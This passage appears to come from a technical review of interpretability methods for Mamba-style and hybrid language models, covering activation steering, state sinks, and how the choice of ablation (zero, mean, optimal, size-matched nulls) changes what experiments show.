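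Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested a standard method on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent model. They used two-option questions about seven behaviours, such as whether a model agrees to let people modify it. The steering vector is the average difference between activations when the answer shows the behaviour and when it doesn't:

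$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{opposite}]$$

The researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8b and at most 0.20 in BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text. The difference doesn't show that Mamba is harder to steer. Paulo and colleagues left their vectors at their natural lengths, because activations differ greatly in size between models and vectors of equal length don't have equal effects. A multiplier of 3 is therefore not the same strength of intervention in both models. They also reported the best layer for each behaviour, and the two models have different numbers of layers to choose from.

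They then computed the same kind of vector for the recurrent state, which a transformer doesn't have. Adding it once to RWKV's state, just before the answer, made the model write a story in French. Steering the residual stream usually means adding the vector at every token, but a single addition to the state carries forward, fading as the state decays.

Steering the state and the stream together changed behaviour only slightly more than steering one of them. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because a change to the stream already flows into the state. The scale used to measure behaviour may also be partly responsible. Suppose each intervention adds 1 to the score of one of two equally likely answers. One intervention raises that answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and both together raise it to 0.88, so the second adds less probability than the first even though the scores add exactly.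 Measuring the scores before softmax would distinguish the two explanations.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) steer individual concepts in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. They estimate how a small change to the residual stream or the state affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives each word one direction in the residual stream and another in the state. To replace "Canada" with "Brazil" at either site, they measure how strongly the activation points along Canada's direction, subtract that amount of Canada's direction, and add the same amount of Brazil's.

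Editing the state alone could make a model name the new concept when asked for an example of a category. It worked less well when the concept was an unstated step towards another answer. If the model has to represent Brazil to name a language, replacing Brazil with Mexico should produce "Spanish", but the model often output "Mexico" instead. The edit had made the word "Mexico" more likely without changing the variable that the rest of the computation used. In Mamba-3, editing the stream and the state together sometimes undid a redirection that had worked with the state alone, so the two sites aren't interchangeable.

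In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rescaled Mamba's existing activations. In the 130-million-parameter model, they chose layer 20, where their analysis suggested that a few parameters handle unusually varied information. They multiplied 435 of its 768 activation components by 5 and another 155 by 2. They derived these settings from general text and did not tune them for each task. They report an average gain of 8.27% on six benchmarks, across five state-space models according to the conference abstract but seven according to the full paper.

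In their control experiment, steering the chosen components left the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, unchanged at 72.5%, although the text reports a 17.5% gain on that benchmark. Steering random components lowered the score to 67.0%, and steering other layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that amplifying the chosen components harms performance less than amplifying others.

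The components' role is uncertain as well. Sunku Mohan and colleagues call them delta-sensitive, meaning they respond to the step size, but chose them because their activity varied most across texts and zeroing them hurt predictions. Neither test changes the step size. They also applied the method to Hyena, which has no such step size, so the components there can't be delta-sensitive in the original sense.

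### Choosing how narrowly to define a role

A narrow definition of the role may match no component. No Mamba component has a strong effect at the early site and little at the late one, so if the definition requires that pattern, Mamba has no counterpart of an MLP. Defining the role as "can be edited to change a fact" is so broad that three of Mamba's matrices qualify.

Broad definitions of "the same role" also include components that compute different things. Suppose one network always pairs a token with the one before it, and another pairs tokens by content. Both output "3" for "A 2 C 3 … C". If a filler word separates each key from its value, only the first network fails. Removing the pairing component from either network would ruin performance on the original task, so judged by ablation, both components would have the same role.

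An interchange intervention on the intermediate step is more informative. The researcher makes a second list that is identical except that "C" goes with "7", then copies activations from a run on the second list into a run on the first. In a transformer that uses induction, the researcher copies the vector at the value's position after the layer that does the pairing. In a Mamba that pairs tokens with its convolution, the researcher copies the convolution's output at every position that the changed value reaches. Both models should then answer "7" when asked about "C" and still answer "2" when asked about "A". This tests whether each site holds a pair that can be replaced. Repeating the test on lists with filler words would show whether the two networks form their pairs in the same way.

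## Ablations that share a name but not an effect

Searching for a component by its role requires investigating each network separately. It is quicker to write one ablation procedure, run it on several architectures and compare the damage. Jiang and Zhang did this for the parts of a network that respond to the start of a text. They ran a grid of ablations on the channels of Mamba-1 and the heads of Mamba-2, then repeated the main ablation on the attention heads of Pythia. Some of these ablations differ between architectures even though they share a name.

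They measured damage in nats, the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms. A rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7, and a rise of 7 nats divides it by about 1,100.

### Attention sinks and state sinks

Transformers attend heavily to the first token of a text, which is often a start marker with no content. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

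Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of the usual explanation for attention sinks, that a head must put its weight on some token because its weights add up to one. The task is to output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. As the error of a single softmax attention layer approaches zero, the weight the layer puts on the start marker at every non-trigger position must approach one. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights no longer have to add up to one, and a layer can do the task perfectly with no weight on the start marker.

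Jiang and Zhang use the term "state sink" for the proposed Mamba analogue, in which boundary tokens such as the start marker and line breaks get large step sizes. They attribute it to how the layer sets its step size for each token. At the start marker there is no old state to clear, so the large step size only affects writing to the state.

An attention sink is measured by its share of what later tokens read, whereas a state sink is measured by how strongly it writes. Later tokens may not read what a state sink wrote. For example, a line break soon after the start marker, with its own large step size, may erase most of what the marker wrote.

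A third measure, a token's weight in the hidden attention matrix, combines writing, decay and reading. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's weight in Falcon-Mamba-7B grew with depth and dominated in the last layers. Ran-Milo had written that sinks do not appear in Mamba-based models, citing knockout experiments in which Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token did little harm. Both findings can be right, because a layer can give a token a large weight without the answer depending on it, for instance if later layers do not use what it contributes.

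Even within Mamba, the choice of measure affects which units seem responsible for the sink. Jiang and Zhang compared their step-size measure with four related ones and predicted that at least three would pick out largely the same units, with an overlap above 0.4 (shared units divided by units in either set). They found overlaps of 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

### Unequal units and unequal thresholds

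To find the units involved, Jiang and Zhang measured the number from which each channel or head computes its step size. They averaged this number over each class of boundary token and subtracted its average over ordinary tokens. A unit is a start specialist if the difference exceeds 0.5 only for the start marker.

By this rule, 29.4% of the channels in Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters) and 5.0% of the heads in Mamba-2 (2.7 billion parameters) are start specialists. A Mamba-2 head contains 64 channels, and each model has about 328,000 channels in total. Ablating the start specialists therefore silences about 96,000 channels in Mamba-1 and about 16,000 in Mamba-2.

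Pythia has no step size, so Jiang and Zhang instead called a head a specialist if its average attention weight on the start marker exceeded 0.10. This threshold applies to how much a head reads from a token, whereas the Mamba threshold applies to how strongly a unit writes one. The Pythia threshold is also easy to pass early in a text. At the sixth token, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start marker a weight of 0.17. In the middle and late layers, between 15% and 97% of heads qualify. A layer where 97% qualify has too few other heads to form an equally large control group.

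| | Mamba-1, 2.8B | Mamba-2, 2.7B | Pythia, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One channel | One head of 64 channels | One attention head |
| Rule for a start specialist | Step-size input at least 0.5 above normal | Step-size input at least 0.5 above normal | Attention weight above 0.10 |
| Share of units selected | 29.4% | 5.0% | 15% to 97% per layer in middle and late layers |
| Extra damage from silencing them, in nats | 2.13 | 1.84 | 1.58 |

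The last row shows how much silencing the specialists raises the loss on the eight tokens after the start marker, minus the rise from silencing an equal number of randomly chosen other units. Each figure is good evidence that the specialists in that model matter more than random units. That the three figures are similar means much less, because each ablation removes a different share of its network.

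### Two operations called "delta zero"

Some of the mismatches are in the ablations themselves. Both versions of Mamba compute the step size as

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(z_t + b), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$$

where $z_t$ depends on the token, $b$ is a learned bias, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. Jiang and Zhang's "delta zero" ablation sets $\Delta_t$ to 0 in Mamba-1. In Mamba-2 it sets $z_t$ to 0, so the step size becomes $\mathrm{softplus}(b)$.

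Suppose, for illustration, that the bias is −2 and $z_t$ is 4 at a line break. The normal step size is softplus(2) ≈ 2.13, so with $A=-1$ the unit keeps 12% of its old state and writes the line break strongly. After Mamba-1's version of the ablation, the step size is 0, so the unit keeps 100% of its old state and writes nothing. After Mamba-2's version, the step size is softplus(−2) ≈ 0.13, so the unit keeps 88% of its old state and still writes the line break weakly.

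The difference is even larger when the ablation covers a whole text. A Mamba-1 channel whose step size is always 0 never writes to its state, which stays at its initial value of zero. The recurrence then outputs nothing, so the ablation is almost the same as silencing the channel, except that the channel's current input can still skip the recurrence through a direct connection. A Mamba-2 head with a constant step size of 0.13 still has a working memory and has only lost the ability to treat some tokens differently from others.

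In the larger Mamba-1 model, "delta zero" raised the loss after the start marker by 1.71 nats, nearly as much as the 1.87 nats from silencing the same channels. In Mamba-2, "delta zero" raised the loss by only 0.03 nats. Jiang and Zhang warn that these figures do not come from the same perturbation.

They also replaced the step size with its median, which is easier to compare because softplus preserves order, and the median step size is therefore the same whether the median is taken before or after softplus. This raised the loss by 0.39 nats in Mamba-1 and 0.03 in Mamba-2, so most of the gap between 1.71 and 0.03 seems to come from the difference in operations. On tokens that precede a line break, however, it raised the loss by 3.03 nats in Mamba-1 and 0.16 in Mamba-2, so the architectures may differ there.

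"Gate one" has a similar problem. In Mamba-2 it sets the gate's multiplier to 1, but in Mamba-1 it sets the input to the SiLU nonlinearity to 1, which makes the multiplier 0.73.

### Step sizes and outputs in Mamba-2

Comparisons between ablations are more reliable within Mamba-2 because the names are consistent there. Altering the input-dependent part of the specialists' step sizes changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats in the two larger models. Silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang selected these heads by their step sizes, but the step sizes' response to the input accounts for little of the heads' effect.

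The 7.3 figure is for predicting line breaks in Wikipedia text. On a more varied corpus, the same ablation raised the loss by 1.6 nats. Both are far above 0.16, but the size of the gap depends on the text.

The experiment also does not show how the heads produce their effect. Zeroing the gate and zeroing the input to the recurrence gave identical results in every test because the layer multiplies the two branches, so the product is zero either way. Jiang and Zhang therefore attribute the effect to the heads' output, but not to either branch.

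### Two sets of heads with 13 in common

Heads outside the specialist set also matter. Jiang and Zhang selected the 254 heads with the highest activation, only 13 of which are among the 254 specialists. Silencing these high-activation heads did 2.40 nats more damage after the start marker than silencing random heads, compared with 1.70 for the specialists in the same analysis.

The 13 shared heads could explain this, so Jiang and Zhang silenced them separately.

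| Heads silenced in Mamba-2, 2.7B | After the start marker | At line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 shared heads | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| The other 241 specialists | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| The other 241 high-activation heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The figures are again nats above random heads. After the start marker, ablating the high-activation heads that aren't specialists does no more damage than ablating random heads, so most of the high-activation set's effect comes from the 13 heads it shares with the specialists. At line breaks, the unshared heads in each set do more damage than random heads, although not equally. The line-break result is therefore better evidence that two separate groups of heads support the same behaviour, as the theory of non-unique explanations would lead us to expect.

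If a transformer ablation removes "the heads that handle the start of the text", at least two Mamba-2 ablations fit that description and could serve as a substitute, but they target mostly different heads.

### A hidden fact and a control that divides the models

To test whether the specialists matter for an ordinary task, Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a 1,024-token text and checked whether the model could retrieve it. They counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. Both large Mamba models succeeded in all 30 trials. Silencing the start specialists made both models fail every trial, while silencing a random set of the same size caused no failures.

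A random set is a weak control, because specialists may be more active than other units. Jiang and Zhang therefore silenced non-specialists that had large step-size inputs, matching the number of specialists at each layer. Mamba-2 still retrieved the fact in every trial, but Mamba-1 never did. The retrieval failure in Mamba-2 therefore seems specific to silencing the start specialists. According to Jiang and Zhang, several different groups of channels are important in Mamba-1.

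There may be a simpler reason for the Mamba-1 result. The control ranks channels by the absolute value of their step-size input, so a strongly negative input counts as large. An input of −7 gives a step size of about 0.0009. With $A=-1$, a channel with that step size still has 40% of its state after 1,000 tokens. If the Mamba-1 control contains many such channels, it removes the ones that could carry a fact across a long text. Ranking the channels by the size of their outputs instead would help test this.

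### Gates shared more coarsely than computation

Jiang and Zhang attribute the difference between the two versions of Mamba to Mamba-2's gating, which is coarser than its computation. In Mamba-1, one channel can specialise in the start marker and another in line breaks. In Mamba-2, the channels of a head share a step size, so each head may have to handle several kinds of boundary token, and the processing of any one kind is spread over many overlapping sets of heads. In support of this, 35.4% of the heads in the larger Mamba-2 model respond to exactly two classes of boundary token, while only 5.0% respond to the start marker alone.

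To test whether any large unit would look less specialised, Jiang and Zhang randomly sorted Mamba-1's channels into groups of up to 64 and classified each group by its average. The share of start specialists stayed at 29% to 30% for every group size, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. Measuring in larger units is therefore not enough to produce the Mamba-2 pattern.

This control is less informative at the group size that matters most. With 64 random channels per group, each group's average is close to its layer's average, so groups in the same layer tend to get the same label. A trained head also differs from a random group because its channels were trained together under one step size. Jiang and Zhang also acknowledge that the two models differ in head dimension, state width and training data. Isolating the cause would require training two models that differ only in whether channels share a step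 size.

### Where zero lies

All the comparisons above also depend on the value that replaces the original. Setting a gate multiplier to 0 blocks the channel's output, and setting a step size to 0 leaves the state untouched. But setting the input to softplus to 0 gives a step size of softplus(0) ≈ 0.69, so with $A=-1$ the unit forgets half its state at every token.

An "off" value can also be far from any value the rest of the network normally receives. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Zeroing the registers in DINOv3 after every layer reduced classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their averages, with matched random noise, or with registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0% to 62.1%.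 So classification depends on having register-like values in those positions, but not on the information specific to each image's registers.

Replacing a token with its average value can also be harmful. When Parodi and colleagues did this to the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros. Zeroing alone would have shown large effects for both kinds of token and hidden the difference between them.

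In Mamba-1, fixing gates at one can be much more disruptive than fixing them at zero. In the model with 130 million parameters, setting the start specialists' gates to zero did 3.8 nats more damage than doing the same to random channels. Setting them to one ("gate one") did 26.6 nats more damage than doing the same to random channels. A model that guessed evenly among some 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so "gate one" must make the model confidently wrong. Jiang and Zhang interpret the larger effect as a sign that selective gating matters. It may also occur because thousands of channels write content that their gates would normally suppress.

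### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that ablation can cause. Deletion removes information that the network needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as something absent from training. A researcher measuring a component's importance wants to capture the damage from deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

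Their method replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact network's output on input $X$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is its output when component $\mathcal{A}$ is set to $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between these two outputs, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs for the task. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

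No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If a method inserts random values, its loss is the average of the losses from inserting each value as a constant, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Any constant deletes all the information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

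The definition doesn't depend on where zero lies. For example, suppose a component outputs 4 or 6 equally often and the network outputs that number. Zero ablation then gives a mean squared error of $(16+36)/2 = 26$. If we subtract 5 from the component's output and add 5 back in the next step, the network computes the same function, but the component outputs −1 or 1, and zero ablation gives an error of only 1. Optimal ablation gives an error of 1 in both versions, because it inserts 5 in the original and 0 in the rewritten one.

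Mean ablation also passes this test, but its result can depend on whether it is applied before or after a nonlinearity. If the input to softplus is −4 or 4 equally often, replacing the input with its mean of 0 gives a step size of 0.69, while averaging the two step sizes gives 2.02. Optimal ablation gives the same result at either site, provided softplus can produce the best step size. Using it for "delta zero" would give Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 one definition instead of two different zeros.

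Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median component, it caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from zero ablation was due to spoofing.

Li and Janson concede that some spoofing can remain, because every available value may convey some information to later layers. The best constant can also hide a component's importance. If the right answer is "yes" for 90% of the test inputs, a constant that makes the network answer "yes" does little damage, even if the component normally determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The result therefore depends on the test inputs, so two architectures need to be compared on the same ones. The method also doesn't settle whether one Mamba-2 head should count as one unit or as 64.

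In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that the exact method became too slow as models grew, so they used a version that needed less compute. In their tests, circuits found by replacing activations with their values on a paired input scored better than circuits found with mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same as each other. But they also evaluated every circuit with paired inputs, which favours circuits found that way.

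### When the replacement value changes the result

The choice of replacement value can matter very little when researchers ablate only a few components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five most important heads for a set of mathematics problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for heads that take over when others fail, reports a stable ranking of heads under four kinds of replacement. A simpler method that ablates one head at a time was more sensitive to the choice, with scores ranging from 0.603 under zero ablation to 0.753 under mean ablation.

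Results are much less stable when an experiment keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else. The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) work when the removed connections carry values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, two circuits for completing a program's documentation scored 0.00, but a third, in another model, scored 0.92. The results suggest that sensitivity to the replacement values grows with the number of connections removed.

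*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a likely reason. Keeping only a circuit means replacing so much of the network that the circuit runs far outside its normal conditions. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping a larger part of the circuit sometimes preserved fewer predictions, which shouldn't happen if the test measured only whether the circuit was sufficient. Removing the circuit from an otherwise intact network gave much steadier results, changing at least 95% of predictions at every circuit size.

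Patching between paired prompts is less disruptive, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that it misses any component that has the same value in both prompts, even if the task depends on it. Mean ablation can catch such a component if its value varies across the wider set of prompts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a stricter test that avoids choosing a single replacement value. It counts a part of a weight matrix as fully unimportant only if removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged.

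The choice of replacement value could matter a great deal for the state sink. The start marker is the same in every text and nothing comes before it, so the internal values at that position don't vary between texts. Replacing those values with their means would change nothing, but setting them to zero would remove a constant that later layers may rely on, much as DINOv3 relies on its registers. Jiang and Zhang's main results come from forcing gates to zero or one, so some of the damage may come from removing this constant. Repeating the ablation on the same heads with mean or optimal values would show how much of the damage comes from lost information about the text.

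## Separating a component's content from its size and position

A well-chosen replacement value doesn't make two ablations equal tests. Replacing a component's output moves the residual stream by some distance, and that distance may be larger in one architecture than in another. The move may also come at a point where the network tolerates little disturbance of any kind. Suppose mean ablation of an attention layer costs one network 3 points of accuracy, and mean ablation of a Mamba layer costs another 1 point. If noise of the same size at the same two places also costs 3 points and 1 point, the experiment has measured how fragile the two places are. It says nothing about what either layer computes. (These figures are invented.)

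### Building a size-matched null

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) test for this in a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba and attention blocks. They pair every ablation with a size-matched null, a control that disturbs the network by the same amount at the same place but carries none of the component's information.

Mean ablation replaces a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ over 256 reference images. This adds $\delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. (Kousar and Zia write $\Delta$ for this difference, but here $\Delta$ is the step size.) Each null adds an altered version of $\delta$ instead.

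- The shuffled null moves the entries of $\delta$ to other channels. Each block has its own permutation, which stays the same for all images and positions, and the researchers average the results over ten permutations.
- The sign-flip null leaves every entry in its channel but reverses the signs of about half of them, chosen at random. It is a weaker control, because the other half still match the real ablation.

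Suppose a block outputs (5, 1, 2) and its average output is (2, 1, 6). Then $\delta$ is (−3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Shuffling $\delta$ can give (4, −3, 0), and flipping its signs can give (3, 0, 4), both also of length 5. The real ablation changes the output to (2, 1, 6), while the two nulls change it to (9, −2, 2) and (8, 1, 6). If a later layer computes whether the first channel exceeds the third, the real ablation reverses the result and neither null does.

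The content effect of block $b$ is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points:

$$C_b = 100 \times (\text{accuracy}_{\text{null}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}})$$

If the network gets 80% of images right under the null and 78.5% under the real ablation, $C_b$ is +1.5. A positive value means that losing this block's output lowers accuracy more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size does, and a negative value means that it lowers accuracy less.

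### Real and null damage in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia ran the test on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Ablating single blocks of MambaVision-T, the smallest of three models, lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, and the nulls lowered it by nearly the same amount. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over the model's 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The test did detect content effects in two classifiers that use only attention. Real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their nulls in DeiT-Small, and by up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T.

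Those figures compare an average for MambaVision with the largest single effects in the other two. Using the same statistic for all three gives a smaller contrast.

| Points of accuracy, except the last row | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from ablating one block | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Average content effect | −0.02 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Largest effect where the real ablation is worse | 0.19 | 1.01 | 4.22 |
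| Largest effect where the null is worse | 0.16 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Content effects relative to damage | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

The averages are close to zero in all three models, because positive and negative effects cancel in Swin-T and DeiT-Small. Block by block, the effects in MambaVision-T are much smaller. But as Kousar and Zia point out, its blocks do little damage to begin with, and a block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. They therefore also divide the content effects by the damage $d_b$ that each real ablation does:

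$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_b C_b^2}{\sum_b d_b^2}}$$

after subtracting an estimate of the noise in $C_b^2$. By this measure MambaVision-T is about level with Swin-T, and the two larger MambaVision models have values of 0.42 and 0.25.

DeiT-Small's $R$ of 0.91 depends heavily on its first layer, and leaving that layer out of the formula lowers $R$ to about 0.46. In that layer, the real ablation causes a 1.4-point drop and the shuffled null a 10.1-point drop. Shuffling can put large values into channels whose values are normally small, so the control may be the more abnormal of the two here. In MambaVision-T, the sign-flip null, which moves nothing between channels, gave almost the same average as the shuffled null, so shuffling doesn't explain the result there.

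MambaVision-T loses 1.13 points when one attention block is ablated, more than for any other block. It loses 1.29 points under the shuffled null at the same place and 1.35 under the sign-flip null, so the loss from ablation doesn't show that the block's content is especially important. A standard analysis would still call it the most important block in the model. Ablating this block also causes the largest disturbance, 30% of the length of the residual stream. Size doesn't fully explain the losses, though, since a disturbance of about 19% lowers the score by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block.

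The result holds for accuracy on clean images. What some blocks computed changed the log-probability of the right class by up to about 0.1 nats but hardly changed its rank, so those blocks mainly affect how confident the model is. On images with added noise, ablating the first Mamba block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its null did.

Resample ablation typically changes a component's output about 1.4 times as much as mean ablation does, because two individual outputs differ more from each other than from the average output. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of size. In MambaVision-T, it did significantly more damage than mean ablation at seven of the 12 blocks. Using resample ablation on one architecture and mean ablation on another would make the disturbances unequal before any comparison.

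### Type and depth

Attention positions in MambaVision are more fragile than Mamba positions. Within each stage of the network, every Mamba block comes before every attention block, so the difference could be due to the type of block or its depth. Kousar and Zia say that their experiments can't separate the two.

Falcon-H1, a hybrid language model, lets researchers separate a component's type from its depth because each block runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) zeroed one type of path in the early, middle or late third of the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The intact model scores 56.8% on MMLU. Its score fell to 25.5% without the early Mamba-2 paths and 27.8% without the early attention paths, but only to 53.8% without the late Mamba-2 paths and 55.3% without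 the late attention paths. Nearly all the variation in these scores comes from the depth of the zeroed paths rather than their type.

The pattern was different on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Removing the early Mamba-2 paths lowered the score from 51.2% to 27.4%, while removing the early attention paths lowered it only to 44.2%. So even at equal depth, which type matters more depends on the task.

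### Blocks that cover for one another

Ablating one block at a time can also hide what a block does. Two blocks may supply the same information, so ablating either one changes little. Or a later block may change its output to compensate when an earlier one is ablated, which researchers call self-repair. In both cases, the damage appears only when several blocks are ablated together.

In MambaVision-T, the performance drops from ablating each of the six attention blocks separately add up to 2.96 points, but ablating all six together causes a drop of 20.6 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the separate drops add up to 1.06 points and the joint drop is 3.9. Across the three model sizes, the drop from removing all blocks of one type was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate drops. The attention blocks in MambaVision-T matter 2.8 times as much as the Mamba blocks when judged by single ablations,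 and 5.3 times as much when judged by group ablations. The ranking of two architectures with different amounts of redundancy could therefore reverse depending on how many blocks a researcher removes.

Some of this compounding has nothing to do with content. Ablations that push the residual stream in the same direction add up, so two disturbances of (3, 0, 0) make one of length 6. If separate permutations turn them into (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), their sum has a length of only 4.2. Kousar and Zia therefore built a second group null that applies one permutation to all blocks of a stage, which keeps the disturbances aligned. In MambaVision-T, this null caused drops of 7.8 points for the attention group and 1.8 for the Mamba group, well below the 20.6 and 3.9 from the real ablations. For pairs of blocks, however, the aligned nulls reproduced most of the compounding, so the evidence for shared content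 is strong only for whole groups.

Hybrid language models show the same effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the three recurrent layers that determine which pair an attention layer looks up work only as a set. Transplanting the output of all three almost always redirected the answer, as described earlier, but when Zeng and colleagues transplanted the output of only one, the answer never changed.

Removal is also a poor guide to how this role varies with model size. Transplanting the corresponding layers redirected the answer in 100% of cases in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, 98% in the 27-billion model, and 75% in a 35-billion mixture-of-experts model, so the layers help determine the answer in all three. Removing them left accuracy at 41%, 100% and 34% respectively. The removal results alone would therefore understate the layers' role in the 27-billion model, the only one that stays fully accurate without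 them.

### Removing attention from hybrid language models

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, ablated attention in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini. They hid a sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of essays and asked the models to find it. When they set every attention head's output to zero while the models wrote their answers, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique that helps recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval. Jamba kept near-perfect retrieval with only about 15% of its heads. Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval "is exclusive to self-attention layers" and that the SSM layers contribute nothing to it.

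The experiment shows that these models need attention for retrieval. It does not show that the SSM layers contribute nothing, because Michalak and Abreu did not test whether retrieval survives when those layers are removed. They also did not remove a random set of components of matching size. Jamba without attention lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, which is some evidence against general damage, but it lost about 42 points on MMLU.

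Retrieval may need both recurrent and attention layers. Zeng and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, recurrent layers determine what to look up and attention layers do the lookup. When the work is divided this way, removing either kind of layer can reduce retrieval accuracy to zero. Removing just the first recurrent layer, with all attention layers intact, lowered retrieval accuracy to 5% or less.

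When Zeng and colleagues replaced the mixing in the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map that treats each token separately, retrieval stayed at 100%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the model lost other abilities. For retrieval, these layers only need to put each token into a form that later layers can use, without carrying anything from one token to another. The large effect of removing the first layer therefore isn't evidence that its memory takes part in retrieval.

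The evidence is stronger for the later recurrent layers that determine what to look up. Zeng and colleagues removed these Mamba-2 layers from the smaller Granite model and replaced them with the Gated DeltaNet layers that play the same role in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Linear maps translated between the two models' activations, and the models' own weights stayed fixed. Accuracy was 1% with the layers removed and 92% with the replacements. In a control that set the replacements' recurrent mixing to zero, accuracy was 28%, so most of the recovery came from the recurrent computation.

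### Removing the recurrent layers

Borobia and colleagues ablated both attention and recurrent components, and their results seem to contradict Michalak and Abreu's emphasis on attention. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers, and to 268,337 without the Gated DeltaNet layers. In Falcon-H1, it rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention, and to 295 without Mamba-2. They conclude that the recurrent pathway contributes most to predicting the next token.

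The two Qwen3.5 ablations remove very different numbers of layers. Removing the 18 DeltaNet layers raised the loss by 10.5 nats, or 0.58 per layer, and removing the 6 attention layers raised it by 4.4 nats, or 0.74 per layer. These averages are rough, since damage doesn't simply add up across layers, but they don't suggest that a DeltaNet layer matters more than an attention layer. DeltaNet layers also have larger outputs, averaging 44% of the length of the residual stream, compared with 36% for attention layers. Falcon-H1 is better evidence for the conclusion because it has equal numbers of Mamba-2 and attention paths. Removing the Mamba-2 paths raised its loss by 4.0 nats, and removing the attention paths raised it by 1.2.

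A control that matches the number of layers removed but not their positions can reverse a conclusion. Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from Qwen3.5 as a control, using five random draws of six layers each. Removing the model's six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625. Four of the random draws averaged 350, so removing attention did more damage than a typical random draw. The fifth draw included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. This raised the average across all five draws to 41,154, which would suggest that attention is unusually dispensable.

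The same weakness affects the comparison with a pure transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing six random layers multiplied its perplexity by about 640,000, compared with about 5,400 for the hybrid. Both models have 24 layers, so each random set of six has a one-in-four chance of including the first layer, and an average over a few sets depends largely on how many include it.

The benchmarks also can't show which type matters more. Removing either type from Qwen3.5 lowered its MMLU score to or below the 25% expected from guessing, and removing the same number of randomly chosen layers gave similar averages across all five benchmarks.

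Borobia and colleagues included no retrieval task, so their results don't conflict with the finding that retrieval fails without attention. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran both ablations on both kinds of task in Qwen3.5.

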